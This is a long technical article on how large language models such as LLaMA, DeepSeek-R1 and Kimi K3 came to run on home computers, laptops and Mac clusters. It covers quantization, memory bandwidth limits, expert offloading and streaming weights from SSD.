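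Methods for storing a language model with few bits per weight already existed. LLM.int8(), from August 2022, does most of the arithmetic in 8 bits and handles a small number of unusually large values separately in 16. The bitsandbytes library includes it. GPTQ, from October 2022, compresses weights to 3 or 4 bits one group at a time and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to make up for the errors so far. Gerganov's first format was cruder than either because it rounded each weight without regard to the others. By 21 March, llama.cpp (2023) could also read LLaMA models compressed with GPTQ.

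Meta's own training choices were the most important preparation for running LLaMA on laptops. Earlier research on getting the best model from a fixed amount of training computation recommended about 200 billion tokens of text for a model of 10 billion parameters, or 20 per parameter. Touvron and colleagues objected that this ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. They argued that a company expecting heavy use should train a smaller model for longer, even if the training is less efficient, because each answer then costs less. They trained the 7B model on a trillion tokens, about 150 per parameter, and found that it was still improving.

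Meta kept the number of weights small to save money in data centres, which also made the models practical to run on laptops. The week between the leak and the first laptop runs was therefore the time it took to connect parts that already existed. If the leaked models had been ten times the size, few people would have had enough memory to use the program Gerganov wrote in an evening.

### Was it a "GPT-3 class" model?

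Willison's phrase is based on the benchmarks in Meta's paper, and it is more accurate for some model sizes than for others. The table lists the memory each model needs, calculated from its parameter count, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects on which guessing gets about 25%. The scores are from Touvron and colleagues. GPT-NeoX is an older open model.

| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 5 bits | MMLU score |
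|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 13 GB | 4.2 GB | 35.1% |
| LLaMA 13B | 26 GB | 8.1 GB | 46.9% |
| LLaMA 33B | 65 GB | 20 GB | 57.8% |
| LLaMA 65B | 130 GB | 41 GB | 63.4% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 40 GB | 12.5 GB | 33.6% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 350 GB | 109 GB | 43.9% |

The 13B model beats GPT-3 by three points on MMLU. On the seven common-sense reasoning tests for which the paper gives figures for both models, it is ahead on five and slightly behind on two. The 7B model is nearly nine points behind GPT-3 on MMLU and ahead on only two of the seven tests. Analytics India Magazine wrote that even the smallest version could beat GPT-3, which these results don't support. The 7B model was also the one run on the Raspberry Pi, the phone and the MacBook Air, so most of that week's striking demonstrations used a model weaker than GPT-3, and only the 13B run used one at GPT-3's level.

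"GPT-3" in these comparisons means the model OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI had improved on it considerably by 2023, and Touvron and colleagues cite a score of 77.4% on MMLU for one of its later models, code-davinci-002. So the laptop was running a model comparable to one almost three years old, and 4-bit compression may have made it weaker. Gerganov wrote at the time that he did not yet know how much compression affected the generated text, and by 12 March the description of llama.cpp (2023) included a request not to judge the models by the program's output.

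LLaMA's output was often worse than the benchmarks suggested. It was a base model, so Meta had trained it only to continue text, not to answer questions or follow instructions. When one user asked for the meaning of life, the reply began with being happy and drifted to "I'm not really a party girl". Presser compared the model to autocomplete in an email program. To learn about relativity, a user had to type "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let the model finish the sentence.

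For several days the prevailing opinion on Twitter was that LLaMA was bad. Presser blamed the settings in Meta's code. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the program that runs it has to choose one. He thought Meta's program chose unlikely tokens too often, and it had no penalty for repetition, so the model tended to repeat itself. After changing these settings, he found the model very close to the largest GPT-3. This was one enthusiast's impression, but the example in llama.cpp's description fits his diagnosis. Given the opening "Building a website can be done in 10 simple steps:", the model lists ten plausible steps and then uses the rest of its 512 tokens to define a website, returning three times to the statement that a website is known as a website when it is hosted. That run used the temperature setting Presser complained about and shows no sign of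 a penalty for repetition.

Presser expected that someone would turn a model like this into a home version of ChatGPT within two years at most, and hoped it would take only one. A first approximation took a week. On 13 March, a Stanford University laboratory released Alpaca, a version of the 7B model further trained on examples of instructions and good responses. An OpenAI model had written the examples, which kept the cost low, and the Stanford group reported that Alpaca behaved much like that model. Results in Meta's paper had already suggested that this would be easy, since a brief round of such training raised the 65B model's MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9%.

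Alpaca made LLaMA 7B far more useful without making it larger, so a computer that could run LLaMA 7B could run Alpaca at the same speed. Creating Alpaca also required a better model to imitate, which ran on OpenAI's servers.

### The 65-billion-parameter model

The 65B model, the largest LLaMA and the one Meta compared with the best models of its time, took longer to become practical. Presser pointed out on 6 March that it could run on a single A100, which rented for about $2 an hour, while a model of this kind usually needed eight. The weights would not fit on that card at 16 bits, so he must have had some compression in mind. For home machines, the first description of llama.cpp offered only a prediction that the model should "in theory" run on a MacBook with 64 GB.

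The arithmetic supports his claim. The 65B model's weights take 41 GB, and llama.cpp supported all four sizes within days. But at the 69 GB per second that the 7B run achieved, the 65B model would write about 1.7 tokens per second, well below reading speed. Five or six tokens per second required more than 200 GB per second, which meant one of Apple's more expensive chips or a pair of 24 GB graphics cards. A few well-equipped hobbyists owned such machines in March 2023. Everyone else had to choose between the 13B and 33B models. The 33B model needed 20 GB and beat GPT-3 on MMLU by 14 points, which made it a better case for Willison's phrase than the model he was running.

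### Larger models that stayed in the data centre

People outside the companies that built large models could get the weights of some of them before LLaMA. Meta made OPT, with 175 billion parameters, in 2022 and gave it to researchers who applied. In July of that year, BigScience, a project of several hundred volunteers that Hugging Face coordinated with money from the French government, released BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters. Anyone could download BLOOM, but it had not become practical on home computers by the time LLaMA leaked eight months later.

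Size is one reason. BLOOM would take 110 GB in llama.cpp's first format, far more memory than Willison's laptop had. A desktop with 128 GB of ordinary memory could have held it, but reading from that memory at 67 GB per second would have limited it to one token every 1.6 seconds.

The other reason is that there was less to gain from running BLOOM. Touvron and colleagues wrote that no existing open model could compete with PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version or the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They put BLOOM's training at about 1.08 million GPU-hours, eight times what Meta used for the 13B model. A hobbyist had little reason to prefer BLOOM, which needed fourteen times as much memory as the 13B model. Presser, who knew the field well, told The Verge that the largest public model so far had 20 billion parameters. BLOOM was nearly nine times larger, and his mistake suggests that it mattered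 little to people who wanted to run a model themselves.

The 20-billion-parameter model he meant was probably GPT-NeoX, which is the more useful comparison. Its weights were free and at 5 bits would have fitted easily on Willison's laptop, but it scored lower on MMLU than LLaMA 7B, which is a third of the size. Small size and open weights had not been enough to produce anything like the events of March 2023. People also needed a model good enough to be worth the trouble of running, and LLaMA 13B was the first such model to fit in 8 GB.

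## DeepSeek-R1 on home servers and Mac clusters

DeepSeek-R1 has about fifty times as many parameters as the LLaMA model on Willison's laptop, and at 4 bits it takes up about 405 GB, compared with 8 GB for the LLaMA model. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. Eight days later Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at Hugging Face, published a parts list for a $6,000 computer that could run the whole model. By 1 February another hobbyist was running it on an old server that cost about $2,000.

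### Why the count starts with DeepSeek-V3

The work took longer than eight days. According to DeepSeek's model card for R1, the company trained R1 from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which it had released in the last week of December 2024. The extra training changed the values of the weights but not their number or arrangement, so a program that could run V3 could run R1 as soon as someone had converted the new file.

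At first llama.cpp could not run V3. When nicoboss, a Hugging Face user, tried to convert the model, the program stopped with a "not supported" error. The programmer Fairydreaming wrote the missing code, and llama.cpp had adopted it by 4 January, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V3 GGUF*, a download page for compressed copies. That was about ten days after V3's release and sixteen days before R1's. EXO Labs, which runs models with Apple's software instead of llama.cpp, also had V3 working on its eight Mac minis before R1's release.

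Carrigan's server came about a month after V3. Part of that delay was probably due to a lack of interest, since V3 never got the worldwide headlines that R1 did. The technical delay was closer to ten days, and even that speed depended on earlier work. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains that V3 took its attention method and its arrangement of experts from DeepSeek-V2, released in 2024, and one team of programmers already had software for running V2 on a single graphics card and a lot of ordinary memory. As with LLaMA, people were quick because most of the parts already existed. Anyone trying to run a large model with an entirely new design would start without those parts and with an error message like nicoboss's.

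### Servers with no graphics card

Carrigan's computer runs the model entirely on two AMD EPYC server processors. PC Gamer's *Today I learned I can run my very own DeepSeek R1 chatbot* lists the other parts: a motherboard that takes both processors, twenty-four memory modules of 32 GB each, a 1 TB drive, a case, a power supply, heatsinks and fans. The memory costs about $3,400, more than half the total, while the exact choice of processor matters little. Together the modules hold 768 GB, enough for the model, and each has its own channel to a processor, so all twenty-four can deliver data at once. With llama.cpp, the machine writes 6 to 8 tokens per second, just above reading speed, or slightly less in a long chat.

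Carrigan used 8 bits per weight because he wanted the model at full quality. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers and published it that way, so an 8-bit copy should lose very little quality. llama.cpp's 8-bit format averages 8.5 bits per weight, including scaling factors, so a file of 671 billion weights takes 713 GB (671 billion × 8.5 ÷ 8). Carrigan estimated that enough graphics memory to hold it would cost more than $100,000.

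His price is at the low end. Hardware Corner's *How Fast Can You Run DeepSeek V3 LLM Model with Dual EPYC* prices the same design at $6,000 to $14,000, depending on where the buyer finds the parts. It reports 6 to 7 tokens per second for V3 at 8 bits and 8 to 9 at 4 bits, which supports Carrigan's speed figure.

The $2,000 server has one processor, an EPYC 7702 from 2019, and 512 GB of an older type of memory. Vansky's *两千刀自家安装Deepseek满血完全版671B人工智能*, a Chinese translation of the builder's own account, reports 3.5 to 4.25 tokens per second at 4 bits. At that speed, most people would have to wait for the text. The server drew 260 watts while working and 60 when idle. The builder was running the memory at a low speed and thought faster modules would help considerably. He warned that the set-up was not easy, but expected people who like tinkering to enjoy it.

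More processor cores don't help much. Geerling's *How is Deepseek R1 on a Raspberry Pi?* reports just over 4 tokens per second from an AmpereOne server with 192 cores and 512 GB of memory, about the same speed as the old EPYC, which has a third as many cores.

The slowest published run was on one of the most expensive machines. ServeTheHome's *Running the Deepseek-R1 671B Model at FP16 Fidelity Alongside Virtualized Workloads* ran R1 at 16 bits on a server with two of AMD's 192-core processors and 1.5 TB of memory. The server cost roughly a tenth as much as a $350,000 to $400,000 GPU system and generated about 1.4 tokens per second on default settings. AMD supplied the hardware and sponsored the article. ServeTheHome recommended 16 bits to avoid losing quality through compression. A commenter objected that DeepSeek had trained the model in 8 bits, so the 16-bit copy takes up twice the memory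 and makes the processors read twice as much data for no gain. The commenter was right, since converting an 8-bit number to 16 bits adds no information.

### Sharing the work with one graphics card

On 10 February 2025, a team at Tsinghua University announced that its program KTransformers could run R1 with a gaming graphics card and a large amount of main memory. The team had already done the same for DeepSeek-V2.

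The program splits the model between the graphics card and main memory. *KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains that the card holds the 17 billion parameters that the model uses for every token. These are mainly the attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier text, and the shared experts. Main memory holds the other 654 billion parameters, which belong to the experts among which the model chooses. Each layer has 256 of these experts and uses eight for a given token, so the processors read about 20 billion parameters per token (654 billion × 8 ÷ 256). Together with the 17 billion on the card, this gives the total of 37 billion parameters that the model uses per token.

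Earlier programs often kept the experts in main memory but copied the chosen ones to the graphics card for each token. The connection to the card carries only about 32 GB per second, far less than main memory can deliver. KTransformers leaves the experts in main memory and runs them on the main processors, so only small intermediate results travel between the processors and the card.

KTransformers' *GPT-4/o1-level Local VSCode Copilot on a Desktop with only 24GB VRAM* (2025) reports that the program ran V3 at 4 bits at 8.73 tokens per second on a single Intel Xeon processor and an RTX 4090D card, using 382 GB of main memory and 14 GB of graphics memory. With both of the machine's processors, it reached 12.2 tokens per second, nearly three times the 4.51 that llama.cpp managed on the same two processors. The speedup over llama.cpp was even larger for reading prompts.

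The test machine combined a graphics card made for gaming desktops with a two-processor server that had 1 TB of memory. TechNode's *Tsinghua University's KTransformers enables full-powered DeepSeek R1 with low-cost graphics card* (2025), citing the Chinese outlet IThome, lists this server among the prerequisites, but its title is misleading because it mentions only the card. Using the second processor also took a lot of extra memory, since the program kept a copy of some weights next to each processor to reduce the traffic between them.

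The team's fastest figures, 13.7 tokens per second at first and up to 16.8 a few days later, use six experts per token instead of eight. The team wrote that this did not change the quality of the output, and its later tests partly support that. When Chen and colleagues left out the two lowest-scoring experts, V3's average score on LiveBench, a set of tests in areas such as coding and mathematics, hardly changed. Leaving out six lowered it by 13.3%. The figures for eight experts are still the fairer comparison with other programs.

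At least one person outside the team repeated the result within days. *Key Highlights From Running DeepSeek R-1 671B on 14x RTX 3090s* (Osman, 2025) describes a six-hour livestream in which R1 ran at 8.24 tokens per second at 4 bits, with an EPYC 7713 processor and 512 GB of memory. The run used only 13 GB of graphics memory, a small part of what Osman's fourteen cards had. His processor is similar to the one in the $2,000 server, so a hobbyist with that server could probably go from 4 tokens per second to about 8 by adding one graphics card and switching programs.

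In October 2025 the team's code became available in SGLang, a widely used server program. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) still recommends 500 GB or more of main memory for models of V3's size. Eight months of software work had made such models faster but had not reduced the memory they need. Chen and colleagues count hundreds of machines running KTransformers for users who need to keep the model on their own premises, a small number for a model that anyone can download.

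### One Mac with 512 GB

In March 2025 Apple began selling the M3 Ultra Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of unified memory, enough to hold R1 at 4 bits on a single desktop computer. This made it much easier to use than a home-built server. The YouTube reviewer Dave2D ran the model on one at 17 to 18 tokens per second, after overriding a macOS setting that normally limits graphics memory to 384 GB. The model needed nearly 450 GB. According to AppleInsider's *Heavily upgraded M3 Ultra Mac Studio is great for AI projects*, the Mac cost $9,499 and drew 160 to 180 watts.

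Two other testers got similar speeds. Weinbach (2025), in *A weekend with Apple’s Mac Studio with M3 Ultra*, measured 19.69 tokens per second on a machine Apple had sent him. MacStories' *Testing DeepSeek R1-0528 on the M3 Ultra Mac Studio* reports about 15 tokens per second for an updated R1 DeepSeek released that May. MacStories also tried the 713 GB version, which was too large to load.

| Machine | Price | Memory | Bits per weight | Tokens per second |
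|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Mac minis (EXO Labs) | not given | 512 GB | 4 | 5.4 |
| Two EPYC processors (PC Gamer) | $6,000 | 768 GB | 8 | 6–8 |
| One EPYC 7702 (Vansky) | $2,000 | 512 GB | 4 | 3.5–4.25 |
| EPYC 7713 and graphics card (Osman) | not given | 512 GB | 4 | 8.2 |
| Two Xeons and graphics card (KTransformers) | not given | 1 TB | 4 | 12.2 |
| Two EPYC 9965 processors (ServeTheHome) | $35,000–40,000 | 1.5 TB | 16 | 1.4 |
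| M3 Ultra Mac Studio (AppleInsider) | $9,499 | 512 GB | 4 | 17–18 |

All these machines have at least 512 GB of memory, and their price doesn't reliably predict their speed. Throughout this period, loading R1 at 4 bits took at least around 400 GB, which cost $2,000 in old server memory and close to $10,000 in a new Mac. For the extra money, the owner got more bandwidth and a good deal less trouble.

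Mixture-of-experts design made these speeds possible. EXO Labs also ran Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on its Mac minis. Although Llama is much smaller than V3, it generated only 0.88 tokens per second, a sixth of V3's speed. If R1 had been dense, the M3 Ultra could have generated at most about 2 tokens per second, and the $2,000 server about one every three seconds. This supports the moving-floor view, since DeepSeek chose the design mainly to make its own training and services cheaper.

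### How far the machines fell short of their limits

The upper limit on speed is memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token. R1 uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token, so a computer reads about 39 GB per token with the 713 GB file and about 22 GB with a 405 GB file at 4 bits.

A server's memory bandwidth is the number of memory channels multiplied by the speed of each. A channel carries 8 bytes per transfer. Hardware Corner's version of the two-processor server uses memory rated at 5,600 million transfers per second, so each channel delivers 44.8 GB per second and all twenty-four deliver 1,075. The EPYC 7702 has eight channels, and its builder ran them at 2,400 million transfers per second, which gives 154 GB per second.

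| Build | Bandwidth | Read per token | Upper limit, tokens per second | Measured | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two EPYC processors, 8 bits | 1,075 GB/s | 39 GB | 27 | 6–7 | about 24% |
| One EPYC 7702, 4 bits | 154 GB/s | 22 GB | 6.9 | 3.5–4.25 | 51–62% |
| M3 Ultra Mac Studio, 4 bits | 819 GB/s | 22 GB | 37 | 17–18 | about 48% |

The cheapest machine came closest to its limit, and the two-processor server fell furthest short. Hardware Corner gives the server's bandwidth as 660 GB per second, well below what its parts imply. Even at that bandwidth, the limit would be 17 tokens per second, and the server would have reached about 39% of it.

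Much of the difference comes from the link between the two processors. Each processor has its own half of the memory and has to fetch anything in the other half over a slower connection. On a server with two Intel processors, Chen and colleagues found that each could read its own memory at 220 GB per second but the other's at 125. When they ran one of V3's expert layers with an existing program, using both processors instead of one cut the time by only 16%, from 6.9 milliseconds to 5.8.

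A program can avoid most of this traffic. KTransformers stores a slice of every expert in each processor's own memory, has each processor compute its own slices, and then adds the results. Chen and colleagues found that this placement made generation up to 1.63 times as fast. Bad placement can have a much larger effect. When ServeTheHome used one processor's cores with the other's memory, along with other poorly matched settings, speed fell to around 0.1 tokens per second. Even its normal runs, at 1.4 tokens per second, read only about 104 GB per second, roughly a tenth of what twenty-four memory channels can deliver. Carrigan knew of the problem, and his setup instructions, covered in Notebookcheck's *Way to run DeepSeek's 671B AI model without expensive GPUs discovered*, include a change to how the machine places data in memory.

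Some of the work of generating a token doesn't depend on the size of the weights. In Hardware Corner's test, going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights cut the amount of data read by a factor of nearly 1.8 but made generation only about 1.3 times as fast. In a machine with a graphics card, some of the remaining time is spent sending jobs to the card. Chen and colleagues counted about 3,000 jobs per token when llama.cpp ran V3, each with a delay of 5 microseconds, or 15 milliseconds in total. KTransformers records the whole sequence once and starts it with a single command, which made generation up to 1.23 times as fast.

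The processors and the card also spend time waiting for each other, because the attention step in one layer normally needs the results of the experts in the layer before. Chen and colleagues let some of the chosen experts deliver their results one layer late. Each layer only adds to a running total, so late results can still be added. In V3 at 16 bits, delaying three of the eight experts kept the processors constantly busy. Speed rose by 33%, from 5.87 to about 7.8 tokens per second, which is about 72% of what the measured memory bandwidth allows. With six experts delayed in a 4-bit version, the average LiveBench score fell by 0.5%.

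### Why long conversations slow down

The attention step explains much of what remains, especially in longer conversations. V3's compressed key-value cache stores 576 numbers per token in each of the 61 layers. The model can rebuild the full keys and values from these numbers for its 128 attention heads, which work in parallel to compare a new token with earlier ones.

A program can calculate with the summary directly, which takes about 17 million operations per earlier token for each new token it writes. For a text of 16,000 tokens, that is over three times as much arithmetic as the weights require. The program can instead rebuild the full keys and values once and store them, but they take up about 5 MB per token, seventy times as much as the summary. The KTransformers team moved attention to the graphics card because it needs so much computation. Carrigan's server and the $2,000 one have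 to compute attention on their main processors.

V3 generated text more slowly on an M3 Ultra as prompts got longer. Hardware Corner reported 21 tokens per second after a 69-token prompt, 17.8 after 1,145 tokens and 5.8 after 15,777. For the longest prompt, a cache of compressed summaries would take just 1.1 GB, adding little to the 22 GB of weights read for each token. A cache of full keys and values would take 79 GB, and reading the combined 101 GB per token would limit the Mac to about 8 tokens per second. The measured speed suggests that the software was storing the full keys and values.

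MacStories' memory trouble suggests the same explanation. Its 4-bit model used 363 GB, but the Mac could not run a conversation with the maximum length set to 32,000 tokens, and the tester had to reduce it to 8,192. Summaries for 32,000 tokens would have taken about 2 GB, while a full cache would have taken 160 GB. If that explanation is right, some of the early runs at home were slower and had shorter length limits than DeepSeek's design required, because the software did not yet use the design's most memory-saving feature.

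### Splitting a model across several machines

If a model doesn't fit in one computer, people can divide it among several, most simply by layer. With two machines and V3's 61 layers, one might hold layers 1 to 30 and the other layers 31 to 61. For each token, the first machine runs its layers and sends a small set of numbers to the second, which finishes the calculation before the first starts on the next token.

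For a single user, only one machine works at any moment, since the next token depends on the last. The total amount of reading is the same as before, and each part happens at the speed of one machine:

time per token = bytes read per token ÷ bandwidth of one machine + time for the transfers

Extra machines therefore add memory but no speed. In *Can Apple’s M3 Ultra Mac Studio Run Full‑Scale DeepSeek R1*, Java Tech Enthusiast describes a run that fits this formula. Two linked M3 Ultra Macs ran R1 at 8 bits, a file too large for either alone, and generated about 11 tokens per second against a theoretical 20. One Mac with enough memory would have a limit of 819 ÷ 39 = 21 tokens per second. EXO Labs' Mac minis also fit the formula. One M4 Pro chip reads 273 GB per second, which limits it to about 12 tokens per second, and all eight together reached less than half of that.

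The other way is to split within layers, often called tensor parallelism. Every machine holds a slice of every layer, and all of them work on the same layer at the same time. Each then has only part of the answer, so they have to exchange and add their results before going on, typically twice per layer:

time per token = bytes read per token ÷ (number of machines × bandwidth) + number of exchanges × delay per exchange

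KTransformers does the same thing with the two processors in a server. The main difficulty with separate computers is the delay in each exchange between them. V3 needs about 122 exchanges per token, and *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, 2025) gives a delay of 300 microseconds between two Macs with the usual kind of connection, so the exchanges would take 37 milliseconds per token. A single M3 Ultra needs only 27 milliseconds to read the weights for a token at 4 bits, so splitting the layers would add more time than it could save.

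Each exchange carries little data, so a faster cable would not have solved the delay. Most of it came from passing every message through the network software and main processor of both computers. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), a technique from supercomputing, one computer reads or writes the other's memory without those steps. According to Apple's *TN3205*, Macs with Thunderbolt 5 ports have supported RDMA since macOS 26.2, which Apple released in December 2025.

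Geerling puts the new delay at under 50 microseconds, which cuts the time spent on exchanges between machines to about 6 milliseconds per token. In the forum thread *macOS 26.2 adds Infiniband over Thunderbolt support*, leman passed on reports of 5 to 9 microseconds from users' testing. Someone in the thread also quoted a statement that splitting each layer across N machines could make them nearly N times as fast as one, with delay as the main obstacle.

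### Four Macs for $40,000

Geerling tested this on four M3 Ultra Mac Studios, two with 512 GB at $11,699 each and two with 256 GB at $8,099, for a total of 1.5 TB and $39,596. Apple lent him the computers, and a company called DeskPi sent the rack. He ran the models with Exo 1.0, EXO Labs' program, which supported direct memory access, and with llama.cpp, which did not and split models by layer. AppleInsider gives the speeds from his charts, in tokens per second:

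| Model and program | One Mac | Two Macs | Four Macs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, 671 billion, Exo | 21.1 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, Exo | 19.5 | 26.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, llama.cpp | 20.4 | 17.2 | 15.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion, Exo | too large | 21.6 | 28.3 |

DeepSeek V3.1 is a later version of V3 with the same number of parameters. The two Qwen3 rows show the difference between the methods most clearly. Under llama.cpp each additional Mac slowed the model down, and under Exo each made it faster. (With DeepSeek on two Macs, Geerling saw a small gain even under llama.cpp, which surprised him and which the formula for splitting by layer doesn't explain.)

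Speed rose much less than in proportion to the number of Macs. DeepSeek V3.1 took 47 milliseconds per token on one Mac, 36 on two and 31 on four. These times fit a split between about 22 milliseconds of work that is divided among the Macs and about 25 that stay the same however many there are. The divided part is close to the time needed to read the weights. If this pattern held, no number of Macs would take the model much beyond 40 tokens per second.

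The cluster is therefore poor value for a model that fits in one Mac. It costs 3.4 times as much as the larger of the two Macs and is 1.5 times as fast. It makes more sense for a model like Kimi K2 Thinking, which takes more than 600 GB and won't fit in any single Mac. Weinbach tested Kimi K2 Thinking on the same combination of Macs, which Apple had also supplied, and published his results on the same day as Geerling. *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) reports 5 tokens per second over a standard connection and 25 with direct memory access, with the cluster drawing under 450 watts.

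Apple had an interest in these results, and both tests used its machines on or near the day the software came out. But neither reviewer recommended buying a cluster. Weinbach asked whether one was worth the money just to run such a model for himself and answered "Absolutely not", because paying a provider per token is cheaper. He thought a cluster suited offices that already owned several of these Macs. Geerling also wrote that he could not justify spending that much.

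Geerling also found the system unreliable. He was using prerelease software, and some models failed to load, so he had to restart the whole cluster repeatedly. Users have to enable direct memory access in each Mac's recovery mode. No Thunderbolt 5 switch exists, so every Mac needs its own cable to every other, which in practice limited a cluster to four Macs.

### The small models that share R1's name

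Many people who believed they had run R1 at home had run one of the six smaller models that DeepSeek released with it. These are dense models of between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, with names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. DeepSeek made them by distillation, using R1 to generate many worked answers and then training existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families to imitate them. Stanford had made Alpaca from LLaMA 7B in much the same way. The distilled models contain none of R1's weights and do not have its mixture-of-experts design.

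Ollama, a popular program for downloading and running models, added to the confusion by listing all of them as "deepseek-r1". A person who typed that name on an ordinary laptop got one of the small models, and reports soon spread of R1 running on phones and single-board computers. Geerling tried the 14-billion-parameter version on a Raspberry Pi 5 and got about 1.2 tokens per second, or 24 with an external graphics card. He explained that this was not the 671-billion-parameter model, and the output of his test program lists it as "qwen2 14B", but a reader still criticised him for adding to the hype.

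DeepSeek reports that the distilled model with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on various benchmarks. The builder of the $2,000 server wrote that the distilled models did poorly beside the full model and that many other models were better. Because the distilled models are smaller models without R1's weights, their speed on a small computer doesn't show how much memory R1 needs. Heavily compressed copies of R1, such as the 1.58-bit version from the company Unsloth, do contain R1's weights, in rounded form.

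The download size usually indicates which model someone has. Geerling's 14-billion-parameter file took about 9 GB, while the full R1 takes about 400 GB at 4 bits. The names were still confusing in May 2025, when DeepSeek updated R1 and also released DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the new version's reasoning.

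## Running a model that does not fit in memory

The computers that ran R1 in the last section held nearly all of it in memory. A program can instead leave most of the weights on disk and fetch them when it needs them, so that a computer can run a model many times larger than its memory. The speed of the disk then matters most:

time per token = bytes read from disk ÷ disk speed + time for everything else

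A fast laptop SSD delivers about 13 GB per second, while the laptop's memory delivers a few hundred. Running a large dense model from the SSD is too slow to be of much use, but a mixture-of-experts model uses so few of its weights per token that a laptop could run one with 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026.

### Memory mapping and the 6 GB mistake

llama.cpp gained this ability in spring 2023, as a side effect of a change that made it start faster. At first the program copied the weights from the file into its own memory. The operating system also keeps recently read files in spare memory, so the weights often took up space twice. Justine (2023), a volunteer on the project, describes how several programmers replaced the copying with memory mapping.

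With memory mapping, the operating system gives the program a range of addresses that correspond to the contents of the file. When the program uses an address whose data isn't in memory yet, the system loads that part of the file in pages, typically of 4,096 bytes. If memory runs short, the system can discard pages, because the file on disk still has them. Justine reports that with memory mapping, llama.cpp loaded LLaMA up to 100 times faster and needed half as much memory.

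Some users soon reported, mistakenly, that the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, which most of them called 30B, needed only about 6 GB of memory, although its file took up 20 GB at 4 bits. They had looked at a counter for the memory that programs claim for themselves. Linux lists the pages of a mapped file separately, as cache, so the counter left out most of the model. All the weights were in memory, because LLaMA is dense and, as Justine points out, a program running it needs every page of them straight away.

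A computer that really had only 6 GB to spare would have had to read about 14 GB from disk for each token. At 3 GB per second, a normal speed for an SSD at the time, that takes nearly 5 seconds. It could take even longer, because operating systems tend to discard the least recently used pages. When a program reads the same 20 GB in the same order for every token, the system may have just discarded the pages the program needs next.

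llama.cpp still relies on memory mapping to run a model that is too big for the computer's memory. In an example from Unsloth's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a guide to running a trillion-parameter model, the speed falls from 5–10 tokens per second to under 1 when the compressed file no longer fits.

### Programs that read from disk on purpose

Researchers also designed systems for this purpose in 2023. FlexGen, by Ying Sheng and colleagues, ran the 175-billion-parameter OPT with a single 16 GB graphics card by spreading the weights over the card, main memory and an SSD. It generated about 1 token per second in total across 144 texts. FlexGen fetched a layer once and used it on many texts before fetching the next, so each text gained a token only about every two and a half minutes. That might be acceptable for processing thousands of documents, but it is too slow for someone waiting for a single answer.

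Mixture-of-experts models made the method more practical for a single user. By the formula for memory, R1 at 1.58 bits per weight takes about 133 GB, but each token uses only 5.5% of the weights, or about 7 GB. A gaming PC with 64 GB of memory can hold nearly half the file, so it has to read about 4 GB per token from the SSD, which takes a little over half a second at 7 GB per second. In early 2025 hobbyists ran compressed copies of R1 on such PCs, and the better machines generated one or two tokens per second.

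By March 2026 people called the technique streaming experts and were trying it on larger models and smaller machines. Willison collected several reports. Dan Woods ran a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in 48 GB of memory, and someone else ran the same model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, ran at about 1.7 tokens per second on a Mac with 128 GB. In June a user ran the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro on a 128 GB MacBook, according to a post collected in Backlist's *DeepSeek V4 Pro streamed from SSD on a 128GB MacBook* (2026).

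### Kimi K3 on a 64 GB laptop

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.78 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and its files take up 1.42 TB. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes running it on eight NVIDIA B300 or AMD MI355X data-centre GPUs as the easiest option.

Within days, a program called WASTE ran the whole model on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. Its developers announced it in a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model and reported a speed of 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second. In one example in Bambini's *The WASTE inference engine*, the program took 49 seconds to write a 16-token answer saying that Rome is the capital of Italy.

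As with LLaMA and R1, part of the work was done before the weights came out. Bambini's team had worked from Moonshot's published description of K3 and a related 48-billion-parameter model. They still had to change the program when they saw the files, which differed from their assumptions in the number of layers and the attention method, among other things.

WASTE splits the model into two parts. The model uses about 60 billion parameters, including the attention layers, for every token. The program stores most of these at 4 bits and keeps them in memory, where they take up 27 GB. The other 2.72 trillion belong to the experts, which stay on the SSD. Each of K3's 92 layers with experts has 896 of them, and the model uses 16 per layer for each token.

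WASTE goes through the layers in order. In each layer, it computes attention using weights already in memory, and then the model's routing step picks 16 experts. The program reuses any of these experts still in memory from earlier tokens and reads the rest from the SSD. Each expert's weights are stored together in the file, so a single read of about 12 MB fetches the whole expert. Memory mapping would instead load it in many small pieces, which is usually slower on SSDs.

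Moonshot published the experts at 4 bits per weight, and WASTE recompresses them to 3, so there is less to read. It uses vector quantization, which replaces weights in groups instead of rounding them one at a time. For each layer, the conversion program prepares three lists, each with 256 typical groups of eight numbers. For every eight weights, it finds the closest match in the first list and subtracts it, then does the same to the remainder with the second list and then the third. Recording each choice from 256 entries takes 8 bits, so the three choices take 24 bits, or 3 bits per weight. This second round of compression loses some accuracy.

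At 3 bits, 2.72 trillion weights take 1,020 GB, and the part in memory brings the total to about 1,047 GB. The announcement gives the file size as 982 GiB, which is 1,054 GB because a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB. Bambini's post gives 982 GB, evidently the same figure with the wrong unit.

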